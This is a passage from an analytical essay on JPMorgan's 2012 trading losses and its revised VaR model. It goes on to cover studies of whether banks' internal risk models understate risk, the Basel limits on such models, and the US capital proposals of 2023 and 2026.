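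The Federal Reserve Office of Inspector General declined to predict whether any of the three examinations would have exposed the weaknesses behind the losses. None could have caught the faulty model, because it did not yet exist. An examination of the CIO's risk management in 2010 might have led examiners to ask how large a share of one market the CIO could hold.

### Did the new model cause the losses?

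Dimon told the Senate Banking Committee in June 2012 that the new model had let the traders take more risk. Levin cited this testimony in his letter to support the claim that the lower VaR had enabled the traders to buy billions of dollars of additional derivatives. Dimon knew how the bank's limits worked but had no direct knowledge of what the traders would have done under the old model. A faulty model was also a more comfortable explanation for a chief executive than a bad strategy that his senior managers had approved.

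Iksil, who was closer to the trading, wrote in a note that the VaR limit had kept the portfolio from going longer. This is good evidence that the limit affected decisions on the desk. It is less clear that the limit could have held, since the CIO's VaR kept rising during the two weeks of the breach.

The CIO exceeded the other limits for weeks without having to sell, which is a reason to doubt that the model mattered. But a breach of the bank-wide VaR limit went to Dimon and Hogan, while Drew could agree to raise the credit-spread limit herself. The new model ended the only breach that required a decision from the top of the bank.

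Dimon and Hogan had raised that limit when asked, but only for eight days and on a forecast that the new model would end the breach. Their approval is therefore weak evidence of what they would have done with no new model on the way. The bank's VaR also exceeded the temporary limit of $140 million before the eight days were over. The Senate Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations published an internal notice that gave the whole bank's VaR as $108 million on the first day of the new model, $53 million less than the day before, so the earlier figure was about $161 million. Under the old model, Dimon and Hogan would have had to choose again by 31 January between a much higher limit and an order to sell, and no document shows which they would have chosen.

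Enforcing a limit would have made the loss smaller, but probably still large. The next table is based on the assumption that losses are proportional to the CIO's VaR under the old model.

| Size of the portfolio | VaR, old model | Estimated loss |
|---|---|---|
| As it was on 6 April | $192m | $6.2bn (actual) |
| Frozen at its size on 27 January | $132m | $4.3bn |
| Cut back to the CIO's limit | $95m | $3.1bn |

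Returning to the limit would have meant cutting the risk by about 28%. The traders had estimated that unwinding 35% of the portfolio would cost up to $516 million, so this cut might have cost about $400 million and brought the total to $3.5 billion. On these figures, 30% to 45% of the loss came from growth that a firm limit would have prevented. The true share could be higher, because a smaller position would have been easier to sell and less tempting for rivals to trade against.

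The strategy came from the order to reduce risk-weighted assets, not from the new model, and the portfolio had already grown rapidly in 2011. At most, the evidence shows that the model change removed an obstacle and probably made the loss larger. It does not show that the bank would have enforced the limit under the old model.

### Penalties and prosecutions

In September 2013 JPMorgan agreed to pay about $920 million to four regulators. In October it also settled with the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC), which regulates much of the US derivatives market.

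| Authority | Penalty |
|---|---|
| OCC | $300m |
| Financial Conduct Authority (United Kingdom) | £137.6m, about $220m |
| Federal Reserve | $200m |
| Securities and Exchange Commission | $200m |
| CFTC | $100m |

The total, about $1.02 billion, was just under 5% of the $21.3 billion JPMorgan earned in 2012. According to the Federal Reserve Office of Inspector General, those earnings were 12% higher than in 2011 despite the trading losses, which never threatened the bank's solvency.

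None of the penalties depended on a finding that staff had falsified the VaR model. The Securities and Exchange Commission's case concerned the bank's weak controls over the prices traders assigned to their positions, and its failure to tell the board's audit committee what it knew. JPMorgan admitted breaking securities law, which was unusual in such settlements. The CFTC's case involved market manipulation. The agency found that the traders had sold an enormous volume of protection on one index at the end of February 2012, with reckless disregard for the effect on its price.

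The bank also dismissed staff and took back some of their pay. Its board halved Dimon's pay for 2012, and Braunstein's fell from $9.5 million to $5 million. In 2016 the Financial Conduct Authority fined Achilles Macris, who ran the CIO's London office, £792,900 for not being open with it about the portfolio's troubles.

US prosecutors charged Martin-Artajo and Grout in August 2013 with conspiring to hide losses by misstating prices. Both denied it. Iksil agreed to cooperate, and prosecutors did not charge him. A Spanish court refused to extradite Martin-Artajo in 2015, and Grout was in France, which does not extradite its own citizens. In July 2017 the prosecutors dropped the charges, saying they could no longer rely on Iksil's testimony because of his recent statements and writings. No criminal court heard the evidence about the prices, and the charges had not covered the VaR model.

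### Levin's recommendations

At the hearing, Levin recommended that banks tell regulators about any new model that substantially lowers measured risk, and that regulators investigate it for signs of manipulation and impose heavy penalties for misconduct. Thomas Curry, the head of the OCC, told the Senate Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations that he would look to add the recommendation to the agency's examination procedures. It would have applied to the January change, since the bank had forecast ten days beforehand that the change would lower measured risk by 44%. It would not apply to a model that understated risk from the day it was introduced, or to one that a bank adjusted in many small steps.

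The OCC had already done a review of this kind at JPMorgan. In September 2012 the bank introduced a third VaR model, which lowered the CIO's VaR by about 20%. The model treated a credit index as a single instrument, whereas the previous model had broken it down into individual companies. The OCC noticed that the investment bank, which by then held the portfolio, would measure the same contracts in two ways. It refused to let the bank use the model to calculate its capital requirements.

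In his letter, Levin went further. He asked regulators to narrow banks' freedom to design their own models and to consider requiring standardised models for every modelled part of risk-weighted assets, including VaR and the CRM. At the time, examiners were expected to question a bank that used unconventional techniques, such as the analyst's untested West End pricing tools. Levin proposed barring such techniques until the bank had shown that they were at least as accurate and reliable as the ones they replaced.

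Reversing the burden of proof addresses the failure in January, when reviewers approved a model without a proper backtest. The case for standardised models is less direct, because Levin's main examples of models that had produced useful warnings, the old VaR model and the CRM, were both built by JPMorgan. The CRM result that alarmed the CIO came from central staff who did not answer to its traders. That supports giving control of a model to staff outside the unit whose positions it limits, which a bank can do without adopting a formula written by regulators.

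## 2013 to 2026: tests of whether banks' own models understate risk

JPMorgan's new VaR model understated risk at a time when a low figure suited the traders. One case is not enough to establish how common this is, especially a case that became famous because its losses were so unusual. Since 2013, supervisors and economists have looked for the same problem across many banks. Some asked banks to estimate the risk of an identical portfolio and compared their answers. Others compared banks' estimates with later defaults or trading losses, and checked whether the banks with the most to gain from low estimates produced the lowest ones.

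### One portfolio, many answers

In 2012 the Basel Committee had 15 international banks run their trading models on the same 26 invented portfolios, so differences in the banks' holdings could not affect the results. For a diversified portfolio, the standard deviation of the capital requirements was 31% of their average. The Committee's *Report on the regulatory consistency of risk-weighted assets for market risk* (2013) attributes about a quarter of this variation to supervisors, who had set some banks' multipliers well above the minimum of 3, with the highest at 5.5. When the Committee applied a multiplier of 3 to every bank, the standard deviation fell to 23% of the average.

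The Basel Committee repeated the exercise in June 2013 with 17 banks and more complicated positions. Its *Regulatory Consistency Assessment Programme (RCAP)* (2013) gives the results for two large combined portfolios, one of which contained only the simpler positions.

| Portfolio | Multipliers | Lowest requirement | Highest requirement | Standard deviation, share of average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
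| Simpler positions | Actual | €8.6m | €18.5m | 24% |
| Simpler positions | All set to 3 | €8.0m | €18.5m | 26% |
| All positions | Actual | €6.3m | €19.7m | 26% |
| All positions | All set to 3 | €6.3m | €19.7m | 30% |

For the portfolio containing all positions, one bank needed three times as much capital as another. This time the supervisors' multipliers slightly reduced the variation between banks. Setting them all to 3 increased it, which suggests that supervisors had tended to give higher multipliers to banks whose models produced lower figures. Nearly all the variation came from the banks' own modelling choices.

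One of the largest differences was in how far the banks let risks offset each other. Their VaR for the combined portfolio was between 60% and 87% lower than the sum of their figures for the separate portfolios. If the separate figures added up to €100 million, the combined figure would be €40 million at one end of that range and €13 million at the other. Diversification could therefore change a bank's reported VaR substantially, and in March 2012 the supervisor of JPMorgan's London traders had named it as one of the arguments the CIO needed to win.

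The length of the price history also mattered. When the Committee recalculated each bank's VaR using the same length of history, cut-off and method of converting one-day results to ten-day results, the variation between banks fell by about a third. The rest came from differences in the gains and losses that banks calculated for the same positions on the same past days.

Ten of the banks also measured seven portfolios of credit tranches and similar products. Three contained tranches of series 9 of the North American investment-grade index, in which the CIO had built its largest position. The CRM results varied more between banks than the VaR results. The standardised figure behind the CRM's 8% floor varied most, because the banks calculated it from their own estimates of default probabilities and losses. Such a floor can stop a bank's requirement from falling too far below its own standardised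 figure, but it does not make requirements comparable between banks.

The Basel Committee acknowledged that because the portfolios were invented, the exercises showed how much results could vary but not how much they do vary for banks' actual positions. The Committee also did not try to judge which models were right. The bank that needed €6.3 million may have understated its risk, or the one that needed €19.7 million may have been too cautious.

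### Estimates for loans

Lending models produced a similar but weaker result. The Basel Committee's *Regulatory consistency of risk-weighted assets in the banking book* (2013) draws on data from more than 100 banks, 32 of which supplied estimates for the same governments, banks and companies. Most of the variation in average risk weights came from differences in what the banks owned, which the rules were meant to reflect.

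The 32 banks largely agreed on which borrowers were riskier, but not on how risky they were. For some outliers, the differences could move a 10% capital ratio by as much as 2 percentage points in either direction, though most banks fell within a narrower range. For a bank with €10 billion of capital and €100 billion of risk-weighted assets, a ratio of 8% would correspond to risk-weighted assets of €125 billion, and a ratio of 12% to about €83 billion.

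The banks had few past defaults on which to base their estimates, so some of the disagreement between them was not deliberate. The estimates varied most for governments, which default least often.

### German loans under two sets of rules

A test for bias needs a comparison in which the bank's incentive changes while the borrower stays the same, and Germany's introduction of Basel II provided one. *The Limits of Model-Based Regulation* (Behn, Haselmann and Vig, 2021) used the German central bank's register of loans of at least €1.5 million from 2008 to 2012. Of the 1,603 banks in the data, 45 had chosen to use their own risk estimates to calculate capital requirements.

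These 45 banks could not switch all their loans at once because supervisors had to approve the models for each portfolio, a process that could take up to five years. In the meantime, the banks estimated default probabilities for all their loans, but the estimates affected capital only in approved portfolios.

Suppose a company borrows from two of these banks, and only the first has an approved model for its portfolio. Both estimate the chance that the company will default within a year. The two estimates should be about the same, because loan contracts usually treat a default on one loan as a default on all of them. But a low estimate lowers required capital only for the first bank.

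For the same company in the same year, banks' estimates of default probability were 22% to 29% lower when they were used to set capital requirements. If the median estimate of 0.38% is too low by that much, correcting it raises the capital requirement by 12.5% to 17.5%.

The estimates that counted were also lower than the actual default rates. They averaged 1.8%, while 2.1% to 3.0% of the loans defaulted each year. For loans still awaiting approval, the estimates averaged 2.6%, and 1.9% to 2.6% defaulted each year.

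Behn and colleagues also sorted the loans in approved portfolios into four equal groups by reported default probability and recalculated the capital requirement from actual defaults.

| Reported default probability | Actual defaults as a multiple of reported | Capital per €100 lent, from reports | Capital per €100 lent, from actual defaults |
|---|---|---|---|
| Up to 0.1% | about 9 | €1.90 | €6.10 |
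| 0.1% to 0.4% | 4.5 | €3.90 | €7.80 |
| 0.4% to 1.1% | 2.7 | €6.70 | €9.40 |
| Above 1.1% | 1.2 | €13.50 | €14.30 |

Required capital rises fastest with estimated default risk among the safest borrowers, so banks gained most from low estimates where the estimates proved least accurate. All four groups of companies defaulted more often than predicted, which random error does not explain. Random error would produce some of this pattern, because the group with the lowest estimated risk would include more companies that the bank had rated too favourably. But the group with the highest estimated risk would include more that it had rated too harshly, and should therefore have defaulted less often than predicted.

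Using actual default rates instead of reported probabilities would have raised the capital requirement for the unsecured part of these loans by €34.7 billion, or 76%. This figure is rough because it treats the default rates of five years that began with a deep recession as the true probabilities.

The recession cannot explain the whole gap, because default estimates for approved portfolios stayed below actual defaults through the recovery, up to 2012. A more serious concern is that portfolios were not approved in random order. Supervisors approved the better-developed models first, which should have made the approved estimates more accurate. But banks still hoping for approval had a reason to look careful. Their estimates for unapproved portfolios were slightly too high in most years, so part of the 22% to 29% gap may reflect that caution, though it would not explain why the approved estimates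 were too low.

The banks charged higher interest on loans in approved portfolios than on other loans, 8.8% on average against 7.9%, although they reported the loans in approved portfolios as safer. Behn and colleagues took this as a sign that the banks understood the real risk. This evidence is weaker than the evidence from defaults, because the researchers had to infer the interest rates from loan balances and companies' accounts, and could do so for only a small part of the sample.

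When an existing borrower's loan moved to the new rules, its estimated default probability did not change significantly, so the banks do not seem to have lowered old figures. The understatement was greater for loans made in the year after the reform than for those made in the year before. Banks may have understated risk without falsifying any numbers, by no longer recording unfavourable impressions, such as doubts about a company's managers, that would have raised the estimates. Behn and colleagues said that their results did not concern outright fraud.

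### US banks rating the same borrowers

Large companies often borrow from a syndicate, a group of banks that each provide part of the loan. In *Banks' Incentives and the Quality of Internal Risk Models*, Plosser and Santos (2014) used confidential data that 15 very large banks had reported to US regulators on 14,870 such loans between 2010 and 2013. They compared each bank's estimate of the borrower's default probability with the syndicate's median estimate.

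Some banks were consistently more optimistic than others. One bank's reported default probabilities averaged 25% below the median, and another's averaged 69% above it. The more optimistic banks tended to have less capital. A bank whose ratio of top-quality capital to RWA was one percentage point lower tended to give estimates about 0.07 percentage points lower, on loans whose median default probability was 0.7%.

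Across whole loan portfolios, the gap in estimated default probability between banks with little capital and banks with plenty reached about one percentage point. Even a smaller change, from 1.5% to 0.8%, reduces the risk weight of a typical loan in the data from about 90% to 75%. For a $100 million loan, that lowers RWA by $15 million and required capital by $1.2 million.

The banks with optimistic estimates of default probability appeared worse capitalised than the others. This is the opposite of what the estimates alone would produce, since understating default probabilities reduces a bank's RWA and makes its capital ratio look higher.

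Plosser and Santos compared each bank with itself over time, to test whether banks with little capital are simply run by people who worry less about risk. They found that a bank's risk estimates were still lower when its capital ratio was lower. The effect was larger for privately held borrowers, where outsiders know less and banks have more room for judgement. The estimates of banks with little capital also explained the interest rates on their own loans less well, which suggests that the bankers who set the rates knew things that the estimates left out.

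The main weakness is that the comparison is with other banks, not with actual defaults. A bank below the median may have been right and its peers too pessimistic. The median was based on few estimates, since an average of only 2.4 reporting banks took part in each loan. Some banks were still in a trial period, during which their estimates did not yet determine their capital requirements, although these banks had reason to expect that the estimates soon would.

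### Trading losses when capital is thin

Trading losses allow a more direct test. A bank may take more risk when its capital is low, but an accurate VaR rises with the risk, so losses should not exceed it more often.

Begley, Purnanandam and Zheng (2017), in *The Strategic Under-Reporting of Bank Risk*, collected VaR figures and exceptions from the 2002 to 2013 published accounts of 16 commercial banks in the United States, Canada and Europe. An accurate model would produce about 0.63 exceptions a quarter. The overall average was lower, at 0.54, but the breakdown by period is less reassuring.

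| Period | Average exceptions per bank per quarter |
|---|---|
| Expected from an accurate model | 0.63 |
| 2002 to 2006 | 0.09 |
| 2007 to 2009 | 1.52 |
| 2010 to 2013 | 0.15 |

The models overstated risk in calm years and understated it in the crisis. This could happen without any bad intent, because VaR relies on past prices. The evidence of bias comes from differences between banks in the same quarter. Begley and colleagues found that a bank whose equity had fallen by one standard deviation had 1.17 more exceptions in the following quarter, after allowing for each bank's usual record and for conditions that affected every bank. Under some simplifying assumptions, they estimated that this meant VaR was about 20% too low. By comparison, the CIO's new model in January 2012 lowered its VaR by 50%, although part of that cut may have been justified.

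There could still be an innocent explanation, since a bank that was badly prepared for the crisis could have both lost capital and had a poor model. The study uses the backtesting zones to separate this from deliberate understatement. The fifth exception in a year takes a bank out of the green zone, raises the multiplier much more than any later exception, and brings extra questions from supervisors. A bank with three recent exceptions therefore has a strong reason to report a cautious VaR, while a bank that already expects to leave the green zone has less reason to.

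Banks heading for the yellow zone averaged 2.38 exceptions in the next quarter, compared with 0.28 for banks likely to stay in the green zone. Much of this difference would arise anyway, because a bank with a bad model tends to have more exceptions both before and after. Begley and colleagues therefore looked only at banks close to the boundary, whose models should be of similar quality, and the gap was still about 2 exceptions. But only 24 of the 445 quarterly observations were in the yellow group, which makes it hard to tell a sudden jump at the boundary from a steady increase as models get worse.

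Low equity was linked to later exceptions mainly in quarters when the whole banking system was under stress. In the last quarter of 2008, after the investment bank Lehman Brothers failed, a one-standard-deviation fall in equity was associated with 4.35 more exceptions. Banks gained most from a low VaR during such periods because raising capital was hardest, but their models were also most likely to fail for other reasons.

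### The choice of method

A bank can get a lower risk figure without making an error by choosing among the methods that the rules allow. In *Strategic Risk-Modelling by Banks*, Mariathasan, Merrouche and Sizova collected details of how banks computed VaR and found that reported risk differed systematically with the simulation method, the holding period and the length of the price history. Banks with low equity tended to choose the less conservative options.

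However, the more conservative option can change with market conditions. In the Basel Committee's 2013 exercise, banks that multiplied a one-day VaR by the square root of ten got higher figures than those that measured ten-day losses directly, but the Committee attributed this to market conditions in those weeks. A bank may also have chosen its method years before its capital became scarce. An association between low equity and lenient methods is therefore suggestive, but would be stronger evidence if banks switched methods just as their capital fell.

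Mariathasan and Merrouche had earlier studied such a change at 115 banks in 21 countries. They found that RWA fell as a share of total assets once supervisors approved a bank's lending models, and that the fall was greatest at weakly capitalised banks. Some fall was expected, because the Basel Committee had designed the rules so that banks using their own estimates would need slightly less capital on average, as a reward for the cost of building the models. Banks could also respond by lending more to safer borrowers. The larger fall at weak banks is harder to explain this way, but the study compared whole balance sheets, so it could not show that any particular loan's risk weight was too low.

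### Evidence that points the other way

In 2002 Jeremy Berkowitz and James O'Brien, the co-author of the precommitment proposal, made the earliest careful study of banks' VaR, covering six large US banks from 1998 to 2000. According to Begley and colleagues, it found that the banks' VaR estimates tended to be too high for a 99% confidence level, overstating risk rather than understating it. The low number of exceptions between 2002 and 2006 fits this finding. If daily results follow a bell curve, 0.09 exceptions a quarter imply a VaR about 28% too high.

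A bank that wanted only to minimise capital would not have overstated its VaR. The simplest explanation is that most of these banks had more capital than they needed and cared more about avoiding supervisors' attention. Overstating VaR costs a bank money every day but keeps it safely in the green zone. Incentives may explain both the caution and the later understatement, since the same bank can prefer a high figure when capital is plentiful and a low one when it is scarce. A long clean record in good years is therefore poor evidence of how a bank will measure its risk in bad ones.

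The Basel Committee also considered some variation between models desirable. If every bank used the same model, they would all miss the same risks, and a fall in prices could push them all to sell the same assets at once. Differences in results can therefore reflect desirable variety as well as manipulation, and the Committee did not say how much variation was acceptable.

The European Central Bank, which supervises the largest banks in the euro area, inspected models at 65 banks and decided in 2021 that the banks could keep using them, but only with corrections. These raised the banks' risk-weighted assets (RWA) by about €275 billion, which equals €22 billion of capital at the 8% minimum requirement. The net increase is good evidence that many models were too lenient. It is weaker evidence about how lenient the average model was, because supervisors look harder for errors that lower capital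 requirements than for errors that raise them.

### JPMorgan's exceptions in 2025

Backtesting was the original safeguard against a VaR that was too low. JPMorgan had two backtesting exceptions in the last quarter of 2024 and two more in the first quarter of 2025, which left it at the edge of the green zone. It had another two in the second quarter, with losses up to 50% larger than the VaR, according to *Double VAR breach in Q2 adds $4.1bn to JP Morgan's market RWAs*, a report on Risk.net. The bank's multiplier rose above 3 for the first time since 2022.

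Global Trading's *JP Morgan slapped with capital penalty after banks lose $631m* reports a new multiplier of 3.5, which the 1996 schedule sets for six exceptions. The article presents the increase as a crackdown by the Federal Reserve, but also quotes people familiar with the bank as saying it followed automatically from the number of exceptions. It adds that JPMorgan had to hold "billions more" in capital, which confuses capital with risk-weighted assets.

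The increase in RWA was $4.1 billion. At 8%, it required about $328 million of capital, or somewhat more once the buffers that regulators add to the minimum are included. If the whole increase came from the multiplier, one can also work backwards to the bank's modelled risk:

| Step | Amount |
|---|---|
| Increase in RWA | $4,100m |
| Divided by 12.5, to get capital | $328m |
| Divided by 0.5, the rise in the multiplier | $656m |
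| Capital at a multiplier of 3 | $1,968m |
| Capital at a multiplier of 3.5 | $2,296m |

The $656 million is the sum of the bank's average ten-day VaR and its average stressed VaR, since the multiplier applies to both.

The penalty was small for a bank of JPMorgan's size. If capital costs 5% a year more than borrowed money, an extra $328 million of capital costs about $16 million a year. JPMorgan's trading revenue averaged $139 million a day that quarter. A multiplier of 3.5 also offsets a VaR understatement of only 14%, less than the 20% that Begley and colleagues estimated for banks short of capital.

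It is unclear whether JPMorgan's model deserved a penalty. In April 2025 President Trump announced new tariffs, and markets swung sharply for weeks. Global Trading reported that Goldman Sachs also had two exceptions that quarter and Morgan Stanley had one, and that exceptions at US banks reached their highest number since 2021. When several banks have exceptions at the same time, a sudden change in the market is a more likely cause than a bad model at each bank. But four of JPMorgan's six exceptions came before April, so the tariffs do not explain its whole record. An accurate model would produce six or more exceptions in a year about 4% of the time.

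The penalty also came late. Nine months passed between the start of the quarter with the first two exceptions and the end of the quarter in which the multiplier rose, whereas the CIO's portfolio had tripled in three months in 2012.

### Variation, error and bias

The Basel Committee's exercises leave little doubt that banks' models differ, since 17 banks with the same positions produced capital requirements that differed by a factor of three. The models also err in both directions. VaR was too high in the calm years before 2007 and too low in the crisis that followed, and German default estimates were too low for five years in a row.

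It is harder to prove that models understate risk when the bank benefits from it, because nobody observes a bank's reasons for choosing an estimate. Each study's result has another possible explanation, such as the order of approvals in Germany, a more relaxed attitude to risk at some lenders in the United States, or poor preparation for the crisis among banks with trading losses. But these explanations have little in common, while a wish to save capital would explain all three results. The German study is the most convincing because it compares estimates for the same company and checks them against actual defaults.

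JPMorgan was therefore probably not the only bank to produce a low figure when it needed one, but its change was unusually large and the losses followed unusually quickly. The studies examined estimates that banks reported to regulators or investors, mostly for the bank as a whole, so they left out the kind of model that failed in January 2012. The CIO's model set the limit for a single unit. That unit's traders stood to gain from a lower figure even if the rest of the bank did not, and no regulator was counting its exceptions.

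## 2016 to 2026: the Basel rules restrict internal models

The Basel Committee published new capital rules for trading in January 2016 and revised them in January 2019. In December 2017, it completed the rest of Basel III, its reforms after the financial crisis. Banks could still use their own models for trading and for much of their lending, but under tighter conditions and with a limit on how much the models could reduce their capital requirements.

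### Trading models

The Basel Committee replaced VaR with expected shortfall, the average loss in the worst 2.5% of cases. If returns follow a bell curve, this is almost the same as the old 99% VaR (2.34 standard deviations instead of 2.33). It is higher when the worst losses are unusually large, because VaR does not reflect the size of losses beyond its cutoff. As with stressed VaR, banks must base expected shortfall on a period of severe stress.

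The Basel rules replaced the ten-day holding period with periods of 10 to 120 days, depending on how long a bank might need to get out of each type of risk. The period is 40 days for the credit spreads of investment-grade companies and 60 days for those of weaker companies. If daily results are independent, a ten-day expected shortfall of $100 million becomes $200 million over 40 days and $245 million over 60. But the period depends on the type of risk, not the size of the position. The CIO would have needed 50 to 75 trading days to sell its largest index position, but its model would have used 40 days, the same as for a bank with a tenth of that position.

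The Committee also limited the benefit of diversification. A bank calculates expected shortfall for all its risks combined and for each broad category of risk separately. It then averages the combined figure and the sum of the separate figures. Under such a rule, BankAmerica's VaR in 1996 would have been $30 million, halfway between its figures for uncorrelated risks ($18 million) and for risks that all moved together ($42 million).

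Under the 1996 rules, good results in one part of a bank could hide a faulty model in another. Banks now need separate permission to use a model for each trading desk, a group of traders who run a defined strategy under one head. Each desk has its own backtest, which still uses VaR because exceptions are easy to count. A desk must switch to the standardised approach if it has more than 12 exceptions in a year at 99% confidence, or more than 30 at 97.5%. An accurate model would produce about a fifth as many. If daily results follow a bell curve, a desk whose VaR was half the true figure would exceed the limit after about 106 trading days, or five months.

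A further test compares two daily profit-and-loss figures for the same positions, one based on the prices the desk uses in its accounts and the other calculated by the risk model from that day's market moves. The two series must be closely correlated, and large gains and losses must be about equally common in both. To check the second condition, the bank compares the share of days on which each series falls below a given profit or loss, and finds the level where the two shares differ most. If they differ by more than 12 percentage points, the desk can no longer use its model.

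A model that reported every gain and loss at half its actual size would pass the correlation test, because its results would rise and fall exactly in step with the desk's, but it would fail the other test. If a desk's daily results follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of $10 million, it loses more than $6.8 million on about 25% of days. The model would show a loss of that size on about 9% of days, a gap of 16 percentage points.

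The last change concerned risks with too few market prices. A bank may model a risk only if it has at least 100 real prices for it in a year, or at least 24 that are spread evenly enough. Other risks carry a separate capital charge based on a stress scenario, with little credit for offsets. This rule was meant for positions like the CIO's tranches, whose recorded prices sometimes stayed the same for days. The Committee went further and stopped banks from modelling tranches and other securitisations at all, which ended the CRM, the model whose results had been JPMorgan's clearest warning.

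### Lending and operational risk

Banks may no longer estimate loss given default (the share of a loan lost if the borrower defaults) for loans to large companies and other banks, which seldom default. They must instead use a figure set by supervisors. Loss given default has the strongest effect of any input on the capital requirement. Banks may still estimate how likely these borrowers are to default, but not below 0.05% a year.

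That minimum is too low to correct the understatement that Behn and colleagues found in banks' estimates for the German companies they rated safest. Those companies defaulted about nine times as often as predicted. A bank could report a 0.08% probability of default for a company whose true probability was 0.7% and still be above the minimum.

The Committee abolished internal models for operational risk. A bank might suffer a very large fraud or lawsuit once in several decades, so it had almost no data for estimating such losses, and supervisors had no practical way to check its estimates. The Committee replaced the models with a formula based mainly on the size of the bank's business.

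### The output floor

The Committee also set an output floor of 72.5%. A bank calculates its total risk-weighted assets twice, first using its models wherever it has permission, then using only standardised approaches. The total it uses for capital can't be lower than 72.5% of the standardised total.

Suppose the standardised approaches give two banks the same $100 billion of RWA, $80 billion for lending and $20 billion for trading.

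| | Lending, modelled | Trading, modelled | Modelled total | Total after the floor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bank A | $50bn | $10bn | $60bn | $72.5bn |
| Bank B | $70bn | $5bn | $75bn | $75bn |

With required capital at 8% of risk-weighted assets, the floor raises Bank A's requirement from $4.8 billion to $5.8 billion. A new model that lowered the bank's modelled total to $50 billion would not reduce that requirement. The floor does not affect Bank B because its lending models produce figures close to the standardised ones, although its trading models produce only a quarter of the standardised figure. The floor therefore limits how much a bank's models can lower its requirement in total, but a bank can still benefit from one very lenient model if its other models are close to the standard.

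It is much stricter than the floor under the CRM, which allowed a reduction of 92%.

### The US proposals of 2023 and 2026

In July 2023 US regulators proposed to stop banks from using internal models for credit and operational risk, but to still allow them for trading. The proposal covered banks with at least $100 billion of assets. It would have raised capital requirements for the affected holding companies by 16%, according to EconoTimes' *Federal Reserve Nears Basel III Proposal and GSIB Surcharge Framework* (2026). Banking Dive puts the increase for the biggest banks at 19%. The law firm Debevoise (2026) describes a "significant backlash" to the proposal. One objection was that lending would move to private funds outside bank regulation. In September 2024 Michael Barr, then the Federal Reserve's vice chair for supervision, outlined a version with a 9% increase for the largest banks,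 but the agencies never formally proposed it.

Barr's successor, Michelle Bowman, started again, and on 19 March 2026 the agencies issued a new proposal that would be compulsory only for the largest and most international banks. It too would remove internal models for credit and operational risk (Federal Reserve, *Regulatory Capital Rule*, 2026), so the two sides in the US dispute largely agree on that point.

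Banks' own judgement would still affect the capital required for some loans. According to Sullivan & Cromwell's *Bank Regulatory Capital* (2026), a loan to a company that the bank rates as investment grade would have a risk weight of 65%, provided the bank's rating system met certain standards. The current standardised weight is 100%, so the lower weight would reduce the capital required for a $100 million loan by $2.8 million. For operational risk, the agencies dropped a multiplier in the 2023 version that could have raised the requirement for banks with a history of large losses.

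For trading, the proposal would replace VaR with expected shortfall and require regulators to approve models desk by desk. It would also introduce a standardised approach, which the Federal Reserve's *Proposals to Modernize the Regulatory Capital Framework* (2026) calls a "credible fallback". This could make it easier for US regulators to reject a bank's model. Since the 1996 rule, they have had no standard formula to use instead for general market movements at banks with large trading books.

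In other respects the proposal is more lenient than the Basel standard. For three years, a desk that failed the profit-and-loss test would not automatically lose its model. In his dissent, *Statement on Bank Capital Proposals by Governor Michael S. Barr* (2026), Barr objected that the proposal also had no output floor and a smaller charge for risks with too little price data. He counted more than 20 material departures from Basel that would lower requirements.

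The missing floor may matter less than Barr suggested. If banks can model only their trading, everything else already counts at its full standardised value. In the example above, lending alone would contribute $80 billion, more than the $72.5 billion floor, whatever the trading model produced. A floor on total RWA could affect only banks with more than 27.5% of their standardised RWA in trading. Regulators would need a separate floor for market risk to constrain other banks' trading models.

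Barr's stronger point is that the proposal would make the standardised figure for trading a cap. If the standardised approach gives $100 million, a bank whose model gives $60 million needs $60 million of capital, and a bank whose model gives $130 million needs $100 million. Even honest errors would then lower the average requirement. Suppose the standardised approach correctly gives $100 million and the model is equally likely to give $80 million or $120 million. The bank would hold $80 million half the time and $100 million the other half, an average of $90 million.

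### How much capital the proposal would remove

The agencies estimated the effect on the largest banks' requirements for common equity, the part of capital that absorbs losses first. Their total included the effects of changes to the Federal Reserve's stress tests, which set an extra buffer for each bank, and to the surcharge for banks whose failure could endanger the global financial system. Sullivan & Cromwell give the first, second and last figures in the table, and the stress-test figure is the remainder.

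| Change | Effect on common equity requirements |
|---|---|
| New Basel rules, including the limits on models | +1.4% |
| Lower surcharge for the most important banks | –2.4% |
| Changes to stress tests | about –3.8% |
| Total | –4.8% |

By these estimates, the rules that include the limits on models would slightly raise requirements, and the other two changes account for the overall reduction. A Federal Reserve official put the reduction at $20 billion to $21 billion, excluding the stress-test and leverage changes, according to National Mortgage News' *Basel, G-SIB proposals lower bank capital across the board*. Barr calculated a reduction of $60 billion for the banks subject to the surcharge, including a recent cut in a separate leverage requirement. The Federal Reserve (2026) announced that the stress-test changes became final on 30 September 2026.

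Banks may need less capital for trading than they do now, although one purpose of the Basel reform was to correct a shortage of it. Barr said that the new market-risk rules and the stress-test changes together would reduce the largest banks' overall requirements by 5.8%. The agencies said that the changes for market and operational risk would largely offset one another. These statements can both be true if requirements rise for operational risk and fall for trading.

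The Federal Reserve Board approved the proposals by six votes to one. The agencies expected capital to fall modestly but stay well above its level before the financial crisis (Federal Reserve, *Agencies request comment on proposals to modernize the regulatory capital framework*, 2026). In a speech published a week earlier (Federal Reserve, 2026), Bowman had said that excessive requirements reduce growth and jobs, and that her staff had judged each requirement on its merits without aiming for a particular total. *Courting Crisis*, by the law professor Jeremy Kress and others, argued that the package would substantially weaken the rules for the largest banks.

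Banks mostly objected that the proposals did not go far enough or were too vague about timing. In *The 2026 GSIB Surcharge Proposal*, a note published by the Financial Services Forum, which represents the largest US banks, Campbell, Flowers and colleagues argued that the surcharge had risen because the economy had grown and that the proposal reversed only part of the increase. Bautzer and Wilkes (2026) reported in *One thing missing from US Basel III proposal* that the trading rules had no start date, which made it hard for risk managers to get money and staff to prepare for them.

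### Deadlines

By early December 2026 the United States still had no final rule. Bowman told Congress on 1 December that she expected the Federal Reserve to vote by the end of the year, according to the Reuters report *Bowman* (Schroeder, 2026). *The Fed Votes Thursday on Bank Capital* (Gayed, 2026), an investment newsletter dated 6 December, cited an official notice scheduling the vote for 10 December.

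Europe acted earlier on most of the package but has repeatedly delayed the trading rules, partly to avoid putting its banks at a disadvantage to American ones. The European Union introduced its output floor in 2025 at 50%, with annual increases to 72.5% in 2030. In June 2025 the European Commission postponed the market-risk rules for a second time, to 1 January 2027. Britain's Prudential Regulation Authority chose the same date for most of its version of the package, but in July 2025 it proposed delaying the rules on trading models until 1 January 2028.

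### Standard formulas or banks' own models

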